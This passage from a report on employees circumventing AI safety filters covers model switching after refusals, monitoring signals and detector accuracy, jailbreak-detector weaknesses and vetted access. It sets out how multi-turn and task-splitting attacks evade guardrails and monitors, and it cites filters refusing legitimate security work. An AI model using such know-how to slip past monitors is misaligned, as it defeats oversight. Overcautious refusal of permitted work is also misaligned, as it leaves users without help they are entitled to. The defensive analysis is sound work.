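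The researchers call these arrangements shadow security. Employees who feel unable to follow the official policy replace it with something they consider safe enough. One interviewee used an unencrypted memory stick and deleted the files afterwards, which is less secure than it seems. The bank's responder might make a similar mistake by removing customers' names from the script but overlooking a password.

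The interviewees were volunteers from one company, so the counts don't give rates for office workers in general. The study still helps explain why discipline alone may not work. If most people at a company use workarounds, the company can't punish them all, and the workarounds remain hidden unless staff have a safe way to report them.

In criminology, neutralisation means using excuses to break a rule without feeling like a wrongdoer. One example is denial of responsibility, in which people tell themselves they had no real choice. *Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) applied the idea to security policies and tested it alongside the deterrent effect of punishment. The results suggested that neutralisation is an important factor in whether people intend to break the rules. However, participants rated how likely they were to do what a character in a hypothetical scenario had done, and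 people don't always behave as they predict.

An AI refusal makes these excuses easy to find. The responder can say that the filter made a mistake, that the bank needed an answer and that nobody suffered, and all three may be true. The excuses may also come more easily when the refusal is from a provider rather than the responder's employer. *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage* (Huang, 2026) describes a planned experiment on this kind of reasoning, which has no results yet. It is based on the idea that people often use unapproved AI to benefit their organisation and may feel both proud and guilty afterwards.

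### Do stricter filters lead to more circumvention?

In the Melbourne survey, policy-breaking uses of AI, such as uploading sensitive data to public tools, were most common among employees who said their organisation banned generative AI (67%). They were less common where a policy guided its use (56%), among those who didn't know whether there was a policy (38%), and where there was none (33%). At first sight, this supports the claim, often made by security vendors and frustrated users, that tighter restrictions drive people to workarounds.

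This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because only 6% of employees reported a ban. People without a policy also have fewer rules to break, and an employer may ban AI because its staff have already misused it. The comparison is also about employers' rules, which may work quite differently from a provider's filter.

Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 comes closer to an experiment, because the decision did not depend on how any particular company's staff behaved. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared the work of more than 36,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The ban changed the quantity and quality of the Italian developers' work, with effects that depended on experience. According to the study, people can easily get around such bans with tools that disguise their location, but doing so also disrupts their work. A safety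 filter blocks only certain requests rather than the whole tool, so most users have much less reason to get around it than to get around a ban.

The competing explanation is that people use unapproved tools mainly because the approved ones are inadequate or nobody stops them. The Journal of Accountancy article cites a survey by the news site Cybernews in which 59% of more than 1,000 US employees used shadow AI. Only 10% said their company strictly prohibited it, so few of the users can have been reacting to a strict ban. About half had approved tools, but just 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Among employees using shadow AI, 57% said their direct managers knew and supported it.

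A lack of suitable tools can affect some employees more than others. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some of the eight people whose companies prohibited generative AI said they had used it secretly. For them, the ban had removed a tool that made the job accessible. One explained that looking for a message in another window during a meeting would keep everyone waiting.

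But employers can't assume that every gap in their AI tools leads directly to more shadow AI use. *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 340 full-time employees, found that inadequate company AI made them more frustrated with their tools but less afraid of falling behind in adopting AI. These two emotions had different effects on shadow AI use.

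The evidence on enforcement is also mixed. Among the PagerDuty respondents who had used AI against what they believed was company policy, 48% had faced formal consequences such as a warning. This suggests that enforcement isn't generally weak, although the survey doesn't show whether it stopped anyone. Uneven enforcement may be the bigger problem, since 81% of respondents thought leaders faced different rules or treatment from everyone else. Many employees also seem open to some restrictions. According to Help Net Security, 70% of those in Lenovo's survey said stricter policies on AI use would reassure them.

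Stricter filters therefore probably increase circumvention among people whose authorised work they block and who have access to another model. Hugging Face's security team fits that description. Across the workforce as a whole, most unapproved use has little to do with safety filters, and inadequate tools and tolerant managers explain much more of it. A direct test would compare how often similar teams switch models before and after a provider tightens a filter for only some of them, but nobody appears to have published one.

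### When the employer approves the switch

A user can switch models after a refusal without breaking the organisation's policy. Suppose the bank approves two hosted models and an open-weight model on its own server, allows incident data in all three, and has no rule against taking a refused request to another model. A responder who is refused by a hosted model and turns to the open-weight one complies with the bank's policy. So does a responder using software the bank has bought to reroute refused requests, if the bank has approved every model on the software's list. Each provider's usage policy still applies.

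Approval has to cover the data and the account as well as the model. A bank might allow a hosted model for public documents but not for customer files, or allow it only through the company login. A user who switches to that model and ignores either condition breaks the policy, even though the model is on the approved list.

Informal permission is harder to judge. In PagerDuty's survey, 87% of office staff believed their leaders trusted them to decide which AI tools suited their work. A manager may tell an employee to use whatever works without having the authority to approve a new supplier or release customer data. At the company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, line managers often tolerated or encouraged workarounds, and the three managers interviewed had received no security training. A programmer who sets up automatic rerouting without asking anyone can create the same confusion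 about what is permitted.

Formal approval settles whether the responder broke a rule, and it can keep the data and logs under the bank's control. But it doesn't limit what people can ask for. If the bank wants only its penetration testers to obtain working exploits, it has to write that rule itself and apply it to all three models. Otherwise, any employee can try each model until one produces an exploit.

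## What monitoring can and cannot detect

A bank that allows only its penetration testers to ask AI for exploits needs a way to detect requests from anyone else. An employee who tries to get around a refusal can leave traces at the AI gateway, with the provider, on the company network and on their device. All of these traces can also have innocent explanations, and the bank's own incident responders will probably leave the most.

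### Signals at the gateway

A gateway with full logging stores each prompt and answer with the time, user and model. Refusals are the simplest signal in that log, and the gateway can recognise most of them from the provider's label or typical refusal phrases. Some blocks, however, appear only as a change of model. When OpenAI's classifiers send a coding request to a weaker model, that model's name appears in the response log, as Vaughan notes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). A gateway can count these cases by comparing the model the employee requested with the one that answered.

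A single refusal is weak evidence that someone asked for something the bank forbids, because filters also refuse a lot of legitimate security work. The gateway also misses a jailbreak that works the first time, because the log then contains a prompt and an answer but no refusal.

Several similar requests in a row suggest that someone is trying to get past a refusal. Software can find such requests by comparing their embeddings, the technique the student competition study used to predict refusals. But people also rephrase a question because the first answer was vague or wrong, and a developer's test program may send almost the same prompt thousands of times a day. Someone has to read both versions of a request to tell an honest rewording, like ExtraHop's, from a dishonest one.

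The clearest sign of model switching is a refused request that is sent again to another model, often with the same file attached. This can be harmless, since some employees put the same question to two models to compare the answers. Automatic rerouting also sends refused requests to another model by design, so the bank has to mark those requests to distinguish them from ones that a person moved. The gateway can match two requests only if both pass through it, so it detects switching between approved models, which the bank has least reason to worry about, but misses a switch to a personal account.

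### What providers detect and what they share

A provider can check all traffic to its own models for misuse, including traffic from personal accounts. Its classifiers score individual requests, and enough high scores can lead to action against a whole account. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI takes action when suspicious cybersecurity activity in an organisation's traffic exceeds a threshold. Vaughan writes that, after repeated flags, OpenAI may reroute all of an account's requests until the user joins the vetted access programme or the measure ends.

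Such flags may come from an attacker, a thief using stolen credentials, or a malware analyst with an unusually heavy workload. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that monitoring may affect security professionals while the company adjusts it, and Vaughan found dozens of reports of false alarms from users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When OpenAI introduced these checks with GPT-5.3-Codex, it planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. The later GPT-5.6 still had some account-level checks.

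Account-level review can uncover operations in which each request looks harmless. According to The Star, Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 espionage campaign by monitoring activity. The article also reports that experts have doubts about this approach, because providers have to track an enormous amount of activity and are wary of barring legitimate users. A provider also cannot see what a user does with a competitor's model.

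Employers can obtain some of the provider's records, but how many depends on the product they buy. For Claude Enterprise, the version of Claude for large organisations, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists chats, uploaded files and coding sessions among the data an employer can retrieve. A simpler audit-log export covers the past 180 days and leaves out chat titles and content, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*. An investigator with only this export could tell that the responder started a chat at 9:40, but not what it was about.

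Companies that build their own tools on Anthropic's developer platform get less monitoring data. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* describes a feed limited to account activity, such as logins and administrative changes. The feed excludes users' interactions with the model and starts only once the customer has enabled it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform Compliance API*. A bank whose responders use a tool built this way has to log prompts and refusals itself, because it can't recover them from the feed later.

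The feed can also show the bank when Anthropic staff view its prompts and responses. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a signed log of these events that customers can verify independently. The log, which is still in beta, helps employers that must tell employees who may read what they type.

### Signals on the network and the device

The bank's web proxy records which sites each device contacts, when, and how much data it sends. Regular traffic to an unapproved AI service suggests shadow AI. A large upload to that service a few minutes after the gateway refuses a request suggests that the employee took the request there. But the employee may only have been reading the service's documentation, or an approved program may have contacted the service to run a built-in AI feature.

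Most web traffic is encrypted, so unless the bank decrypts it, the proxy records the address of the service but not the prompt. It may also be unable to tell a company account from a personal one with the same provider, since both connect to the same address.

On a work laptop, endpoint management software can list the installed programs and report very large model files or long periods of heavy graphics processor use. Together these suggest that someone is running a local model. But developers and data scientists may do this for work, and some ordinary programs now include a small model. Video editing also keeps a graphics processor busy.

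Finding the model doesn't show what anyone asked it. A search of laptops will find only fairly small models, because one the size of GLM-5.2 needs several data-centre GPUs. The bank would have to check its servers and cloud bills to find a model that large. Like the bank's other controls, these checks mostly can't cover an employee's own phone and home computer.

### How accurate jailbreak detectors are

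A jailbreak detector examines the prompt, the answer or the model's internal activity, whereas the signals described so far depend on what users do after a refusal. The detector's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of jailbreak attempts it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

Wang and colleagues tested nine guardrails on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, against nine kinds of jailbreak. Without a guardrail, 23.7% of attacks succeeded on average. The best guardrail reduced this to 13.5%. One attack, which adapts to the model's replies over a conversation, still succeeded more than 90% of the time against most guardrails.

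Guardrails' false-positive rates reached 8.3% on ordinary requests and 22.1% on harmless requests that sound harmful. A malware analyst's prompts are much closer to the second kind. Checking the model's answer as well as the prompt cut the false-positive rate of one guardrail, WildGuard, on the second kind from over 10% to under 5%. Most guardrails delayed the answer by half a second or less, but GuardReasoner, which did best against the attacks, was among the slowest and used the most memory.

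Providers have done better on the narrower problem of detecting weapons-related misuse. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's two-stage weapons classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues report only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, and the system needs roughly one-fortieth of the computing used by an earlier design that ran all traffic through one large classifier. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that Anthropic's first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and that Anthropic now puts the figure at about 1%. According to the same paper, OpenAI's most thorough check sometimes runs in the background to avoid slowing the conversation. It may therefore detect misuse only after the user has the answer.

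Those systems protect the providers' own models. A bank that hosts an open-weight model needs its own detector, and because it controls the model, it can use one that reads the model's internal activity. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four such detectors on four small open-weight models with twelve families of jailbreak. Each detector scores each prompt and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator.

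The researchers set the detectors' threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. One detector, MTK, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Real users write less tidily than the people who compile test sets, so a vendor's false-positive rate may not hold on a bank's own traffic.

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false positives back to around 5%, but the detectors then missed most attacks of certain kinds. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.2% of one family of attacks, even though its AUC for that family was 0.918. AUC measures only how well a detector ranks prompts, so attacks can score below a strict threshold even when AUC is high. With false positives limited to 1%, none of the four detectors averaged more than 41.6% sensitivity on any model.

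When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of the missed attack to MTK's reference data, sensitivity to that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average sensitivity to the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change didn't improve detection of the missed attack and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Because an update that improves detection of one attack can weaken detection of others, the bank would have to retest the detector on every kind of attack. The attackers in this study used published jailbreaks and didn't try to avoid detection, so results could be worse against people who do.

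### Misuse spread over many requests

Someone may spread a harmful task over many requests, as the GTG-1002 operators did. One response is to score every message and raise an alarm when the total gets too high. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that, in a set of 6,000 conversations, a monitor of this type caught only 306 (12.1%) of the 2,526 that ended in a successful jailbreak. It also raised an alarm on 15.1% of the clean conversations. Only 36.9% of its alarms were right, while random alarms would have been right about 42.1% of the time, because that share of the conversations contained a successful jailbreak.

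Tracking what a user has obtained works better than adding up how suspicious each message sounds. For *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), experts listed the components that an attack requires. After each session, a language model checks which of these the answers have supplied, and the system adds them to a running list for that user. The system flags the user when the list covers enough of any one attack. In 336 test scenarios, this method had a sensitivity of 75.0%, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately.

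The attacks covered only phishing and home-made incendiary devices, and the method can't detect an attack that nobody has broken down in advance. It also follows only one user account at a time. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) links activity across accounts. Its monitor groups similar requests from all users, and when a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. With 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, it caught 65.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a standard monitor at the same rate. It added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

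Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for attacks split across accounts, but found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks because people reuse variants of the same prompt. This could help an employer whose staff copy jailbreaks from the same forum. But the monitor's advantage over a standard one shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and a determined attacker could still hide part of the work. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) had already found that splitting up a task often defeated a monitor that tracked users across conversations.

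These methods require keeping and searching a long history of users' prompts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) lists privacy, consent and retention among the resulting problems, and notes that gaps remain when one person uses several providers. It also says its experiments can't establish how common such attacks are, because that would require private logs from real services.

### Why most alerts are false

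In the Magnet tests, 96.2% of the alerts from the detector that judged each session separately were correct. An employer should expect a lower percentage, because the researchers balanced their test set between attacks and harmless conversations, while almost everything office staff send is harmless.

Suppose that the bank's staff and software send 200,000 prompts a day and that 20 of them are attempts to circumvent a safeguard. Suppose also that a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, which is far better than anything Tehabsim and colleagues measured. It would flag 18 of the 20 attempts and about 2,000 of the other 199,980 prompts. The bank would get about 2,018 alerts a day, and about 0.9% of them would be real attempts.

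In general, if a fraction *b* of prompts are attempts, and the detector has sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, then

precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the share of alerts that are correct depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would add two correct alerts a day and leave the 2,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in every 11,000 harmless prompts. Precision also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If half of the Magnet test scenarios were attacks, the detector with 96.2% precision had a false-positive rate of about 1.8%. With one attack in every 10,000 sessions, only about one in 400 of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

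At five minutes per alert, 2,018 alerts would take 21 analysts an eight-hour day. The bank could reduce the load by running the detector only on prompts that follow a refusal and resemble the refused request. Suppose this rule leaves 2,000 prompts a day, including 15 of the 20 attempts. The detector would flag 13.5 of the 15 on average, plus 1% of the 1,985 harmless prompts, which is about 20. That makes about 33 alerts a day, about 40% of them real attempts, and one analyst could review them in under three hours.

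However, the bank now misses about a third of all attempts. Five never reach the detector because they don't follow a refusal, for example when a jailbreak works the first time. The detector misses another one or two.

The 40% figure is also optimistic because it assumes that the detector's false-positive rate stays at 1% on the smaller pool. The rule has removed requests that a detector easily recognises as harmless, such as those about spreadsheets and meeting notes. The remaining requests are mostly legitimate work that one safeguard has already mistaken for an attack, and the detector is likely to make the same mistake. The table shows the results if it flags 10% of these legitimate requests, or 22.1%, the highest rate that Wang and colleagues found on harmless requests that sound harmful.

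| Prompts checked | False-positive rate | Alerts per day | Alerts that are right | Attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 | 1% | 2,018 | 0.9% | 2 of 20 |
| 2,000 after a refusal | 1% | 33 | 40% | 6 or 7 of 20 |
| 2,000 after a refusal | 10% | 212 | 6% | 6 or 7 of 20 |
| 2,000 after a refusal | 22.1% | 452 | 3% | 6 or 7 of 20 |

Sensitivity may also drop, because users usually change the prompt after a refusal. The narrower search still produces far fewer alerts than checking everything. But a correct alert means only that someone tried to get around a safeguard, and that person may be an incident responder whose authorised request the filter should have allowed.

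### Measuring the refusal rate

Cisco Talos advises security teams to start by auditing their refusal rate, because it is the most direct measure of how much refusals hinder them. Talos also warns of model drift, in which a provider's updates subtly change how a model behaves. A team that tracks refusals weekly may notice such a change even if the provider never announces it.

The refusal rate is the number of refused requests divided by all requests. The bank needs a separate rate for each model and type of work, because in a bank-wide figure, thousands of harmless requests from other departments would hide a filter that blocks half of all malware analysis. It should count fallbacks to a weaker model as well as outright refusals. It also helps to record whether the user then gave up, reworded the request or moved it to another model.

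Small teams can easily misread these numbers. If a model refuses 12 of 100 requests in a week, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, so 16 refusals the following week may be chance. The team may also have asked different questions. Sending each model the same few hundred approved requests every week would let the team distinguish changes in the model from changes in the work.

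A falling refusal rate may mean that the filter has improved, or that analysts have given up on the approved model and taken their questions elsewhere. Comparing refusals with the total number of requests would help distinguish the two, because a better filter shouldn't make people use the model less.

Talos regards refusals during an incident as a structural failure of the security team's AI tools. That makes sense when the company has authorised the team's work, but across a whole company some refusals are correct, so a log of refusals can be evidence of either misuse or a bad filter. Suppose a bank's log contains 60 refusals from Monday. If they came from eight malware analysts with open cases, the day after a provider updated its safeguards, the filter is the likely cause. If all 60 came from one account in the payments department, at night, and concerned ways into another company's network,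 the bank should suspect misuse or a stolen login.

Many cases will be less clear. One analyst may receive most of the refusals because they have the only malware case that week. Someone then has to read a sample of the prompts, check them against the case files and ask the analyst about them. If the filter is blocking legitimate work, the bank can report the refusals to the provider or use one of the approved routes described in the next section.

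One of Talos's proposals is for the gateway to automatically reroute refused requests to a less restricted model that the organisation controls. This would make the log more important, because staff would no longer notice refusals and complain about them, and the log might be the only evidence that a filter had become stricter.

### Legal limits on monitoring staff

An employee's prompts can reveal much more about them than a list of the websites they visit. People ask AI models about their health, their debts and how to deal with a difficult manager, sometimes on the company account. Employers in the EU, the UK and the US may monitor work systems, but under different conditions.

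In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a legal basis and a specific purpose for monitoring, collect only the data it needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. If monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the employer must assess its impact beforehand. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees can't easily say no to their employer. The EU's data protection authorities took this view in a 2017 joint opinion on data processing at work, where they also told employers to give prevention much more weight than detection. By that reasoning, blocking an unapproved AI service is better than recording everyone who visits it.

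The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. A bank could break this rule if it let a jailbreak detector suspend employees without human review, and most of the detector's alerts would also be wrong. Member states can add their own rules. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect, have a say in whether and how employers introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

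In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect an employee's privacy. His company had read messages on an account he had opened for work, then dismissed him for personal use of its internet connection. Among other things, the Romanian courts had not established whether the company told him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. An employer that wants to read employees' prompts should be ready to answer the same questions.

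That judgment rests on the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK, and the UK has its own version of the GDPR. In 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers. Under the guidance, employers must tell workers what they monitor and why, and must use the least intrusive means of achieving their purpose. They may monitor covertly only in exceptional circumstances. Workers can ask for copies of the personal data collected, which could include a detector's alerts about them. According to the guidance, people expect more privacy at home, which matters for a responder who uses a work laptop there.

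US law gives employers more freedom. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits intercepting communications but makes exceptions for consent and for some business uses, and employers often get consent through their written policies. New York also requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and to get their acknowledgement. Connecticut and Delaware require notice too. California's privacy law gives employees of the larger companies it covers the right to know what personal information their employer collects.

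The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the US when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. An employer may break this federal law if it searches its AI logs for joint complaints about pay that employees drafted with the company's model.

Heavy monitoring, even when it is legal, can discourage the people whose reports the bank needs. An incident responder who expects a warning for every retry may stop using the company account, and the bank would then also lose its log of their prompts. The bank can avoid much of this by counting refusals by team, without names, and reading an individual's prompts only when a reviewer has a specific reason. In a team of two or three, though, even an anonymous count may identify someone.

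## Approved routes for work that models refuse

If a bank sees in its logs that a filter keeps blocking its malware analysts, it can report the problem to the provider, but the analysts still have cases to finish. The bank can also apply for vetted access, run an open-weight model on its own servers, or set up a procedure for approving exceptions. These options work best together, because vetted access has to be in place before an incident and an exception achieves little unless the bank already has another approved model for the work.

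### Vetted access for security work

Anthropic's generally available models have safeguards that block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The Cyber Verification Program loosens those safeguards for security professionals Anthropic has checked. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, was originally called Trusted Access for Cyber. The terms below come from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak, as they stood around the start of December 2026.

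| | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: Red Team Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Advanced authorised testing, vulnerability research |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations and individuals | Organisations |
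| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | None given | None given |
| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None given | None given |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Separate from the programme | Separate from the programme |
| Work for clients | Needs separate approval | Needs separate approval | Not allowed | Not allowed |

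Anthropic also offers Specialized Access to teams that test systems such as power grids or the networks banks use to send each other money. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government review every applicant together. Operating critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, so most banks belong in Defense Access.

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must supply evidence of its work or qualifications and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A filter can't get this information from a prompt, although Anthropic mostly relies on the customer to report it truthfully.

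OpenAI also checks individuals' government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individual members must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Someone who loses every way to sign in can use a recovery key, but OpenAI then imposes a 48-hour wait. That could outlast the incident they are responding to, so a spare security key is worth buying.

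Approved users still face restrictions. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI prohibits testing systems that the customer neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. Both companies warn that their models will still refuse some requests from approved users. Anthropic's programme leaves its biology safeguards unchanged.

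Approval often has no effect until an administrator assigns the access. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the bank can give access to particular roles. On the smaller Team plan, every user gets access, so the bank couldn't limit it to security staff. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts towards the Red Team limit, and if the total exceeds 75, the whole organisation loses access until it removes someone. A manager who adds people during an incident could therefore lock out the entire team.

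The Daybreak setting is off by default, and users have to turn it on themselves in the Codex app. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra, so a responder who picks the latest model still gets the standard safeguards.

Red allows far more offensive work than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red, completed 95.0%.

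These figures also show that removing the outer filters isn't always enough. Blue removes them from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model still refused almost every request in OpenAI's test. Saebo and colleagues found that nearly all of the closed models' refusals came from such filters, but that doesn't mean the models would have complied without them. OpenAI's test measured whether a model responded, not how good its answer was, and it concentrated on offensive tasks, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps someone who analyses malware. But a penetration tester with only Blue has almost as much reason to try another company's model as before.

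In November, OpenAI added a more capable model to Red, which users need further approval to access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. If that training works, it addresses the risk that an honest tester's AI agent accidentally enters someone else's system, which vetting doesn't address.

### Complaints about vetting

Claude Code refused to finish a one-line fix for the product engineer who writes ./techtipsy. The engineer never joined Anthropic's programme. The prospect of applying was enough to make them switch to GLM-5.3, which they used through a host in the EU. The model confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result.

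Part of that complaint is more about the filter than the vetting, because with a better filter the engineer wouldn't have needed to apply. According to Anthropic's help page, customers don't need the programme for everyday secure development, such as reviewing code and patching known issues, which is close to what the engineer was doing.

In October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days, and by December its target for Defense Access was two days. A two-day wait is reasonable for a team preparing for future incidents, but too long for one that applies after a break-in.

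The engineer also objected that members forfeit any exemption from data retention, which is true for many customers but not all. An organisation that already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it inside the programme for internal work. Customers who reach Claude through another company's software may have less choice. *Cyber Safeguards*, from the coding-tool maker Cursor, warns that zero data retention is off for requests to the Claude models Cursor offers through the programme. The customer-held records that Anthropic announced in September would ease this problem, but its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a phased rollout to eligible customers only.

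Applicants may never learn why they were rejected. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports being turned down after passing the identity check. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not explain or override the result, and that there were no retries or appeals. OpenAI's current help page says some applicants may get another attempt, but support staff still can't change a decision. OpenAI has also removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, without promising to restore their access.

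An applicant's location can matter as much as its work. Daybreak isn't available in every region. In October, Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A security company could therefore be refused because of its government or its clients, however careful its staff are.

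Vetting users can change whether a provider should answer a request. In the earlier example, the provider did better to refuse everyone even though only one sender in 5,000 was an attacker. If identity checks reduce that to one in 50,000, answering the same request with the same model becomes the better choice. The checks reduce the share of attackers by making it harder for them to open new accounts and by giving the provider someone to hold responsible.

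A stolen account would undo much of that benefit, which explains the security keys and Anthropic's rule that API keys (passwords for software) expire within seven days. From December 15, Defense Access will not allow API keys at all. Retained records let the provider look for misuse that nobody could detect in a single request. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says specialists accept closer surveillance in return for Claude without its filters, but some blocks remain.

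OpenAI doesn't present vetting as complete protection, and writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An approved employee can still turn malicious, and people can hide their purpose, as the biology researchers did before Anthropic cut them off.

These arguments are stronger for identity checks and record-keeping than for unexplained decisions. A provider may have good reasons not to tell a suspected criminal which check failed, but it could publish how many applicants it accepts and rejects and how long they wait. Neither company gives the numbers accepted or rejected on its help pages, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate applicants the programmes turn away.

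### Vetted access for biology

Biologists have fewer options than security teams. OpenAI offers one route to its general models and another to GPT-Rosalind, its family of life science models. The company acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

The route to the general models is open to organisations whose biology research fits their mission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and describe their intended use of the models. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. The terms also refer to channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. A customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects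 misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund.

GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery as suitable for everyday work such as reading papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and Research as suitable for frontier biology. Discovery has stricter monitoring. Both are for internal use only, and approval doesn't include zero data retention. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Labs at US universities have a separate academic plan, while labs elsewhere need an Enterprise or Business agreement. Independent biologists can't apply as individuals, although Daybreak Blue accepts individual applications.

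Anthropic was at an earlier stage in September, when its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives members Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to open the programme to more scientists. At that time, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

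### Running an approved model in house

An organisation that runs its own open-weight model doesn't have to persuade a provider that its work is legitimate. Hugging Face recommends testing such a model before an incident, as do SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in their post-mortem. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, argues in a post for SANS that a tested model is a fallback and an exception process is not.

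Cisco Talos weighs several ways to provide an approved route. An organisation has the most control if it hosts the model on its own hardware, but processors can take months to buy and few security teams have staff who can run them. Companies such as Baseten and Together AI will run a model of the customer's choice on hardware they manage, but dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity can bring back the filters and data-sharing problems the customer wanted to avoid. Talos also proposes a rerouting gateway, which requires the organisation to run two systems and make sure both interpret a prompt the same way.

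Its most speculative idea is for an industry to fund and jointly govern a shared model. Banks already exchange information about threats, so this isn't far-fetched. But the members would have to agree on who may ask for what, and during an attack on the whole sector they would all need the same machines at once. For a bank that needs the model only a few weeks a year, renting dedicated capacity looks more practical, if the contract guarantees access during an emergency and bars the host from keeping prompts.

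The bank should test the model on its own closed cases, where investigators already know what happened, to see whether the model puts events in the right order, invents evidence, or refuses. Twenty cases would be a useful start, but if the model gets 18 right, its true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Some cases should contain misleading material. In the Hugging Face breach, the logs included the attacking agents' monologues and test code that looked like real rootkits (malware that hides itself). The company couldn't tell the test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The bank also has to test the model against agent hijacking.

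Once the provider's safeguards are gone, the bank has to replace them. The table shows one way to do this. It draws on the post-mortem's call for named owners and on OpenAI's advice to users of its cyber models to isolate agents, monitor them and define what they may do.

| What the provider did | What the bank can do instead |
|---|---|
| Checked who could use looser safeguards | Keep a list of named users, require the company login and review the list every quarter |
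| Filtered prompts and answers | Write down which tasks each role may request, and block the rest where software can recognise them |
| Trained the model to refuse | Run agents on an isolated server with no route to the internet or to production systems |
| Watched accounts for misuse | Store prompts, answers and agent actions where users can't edit them, and have someone outside the team read samples |
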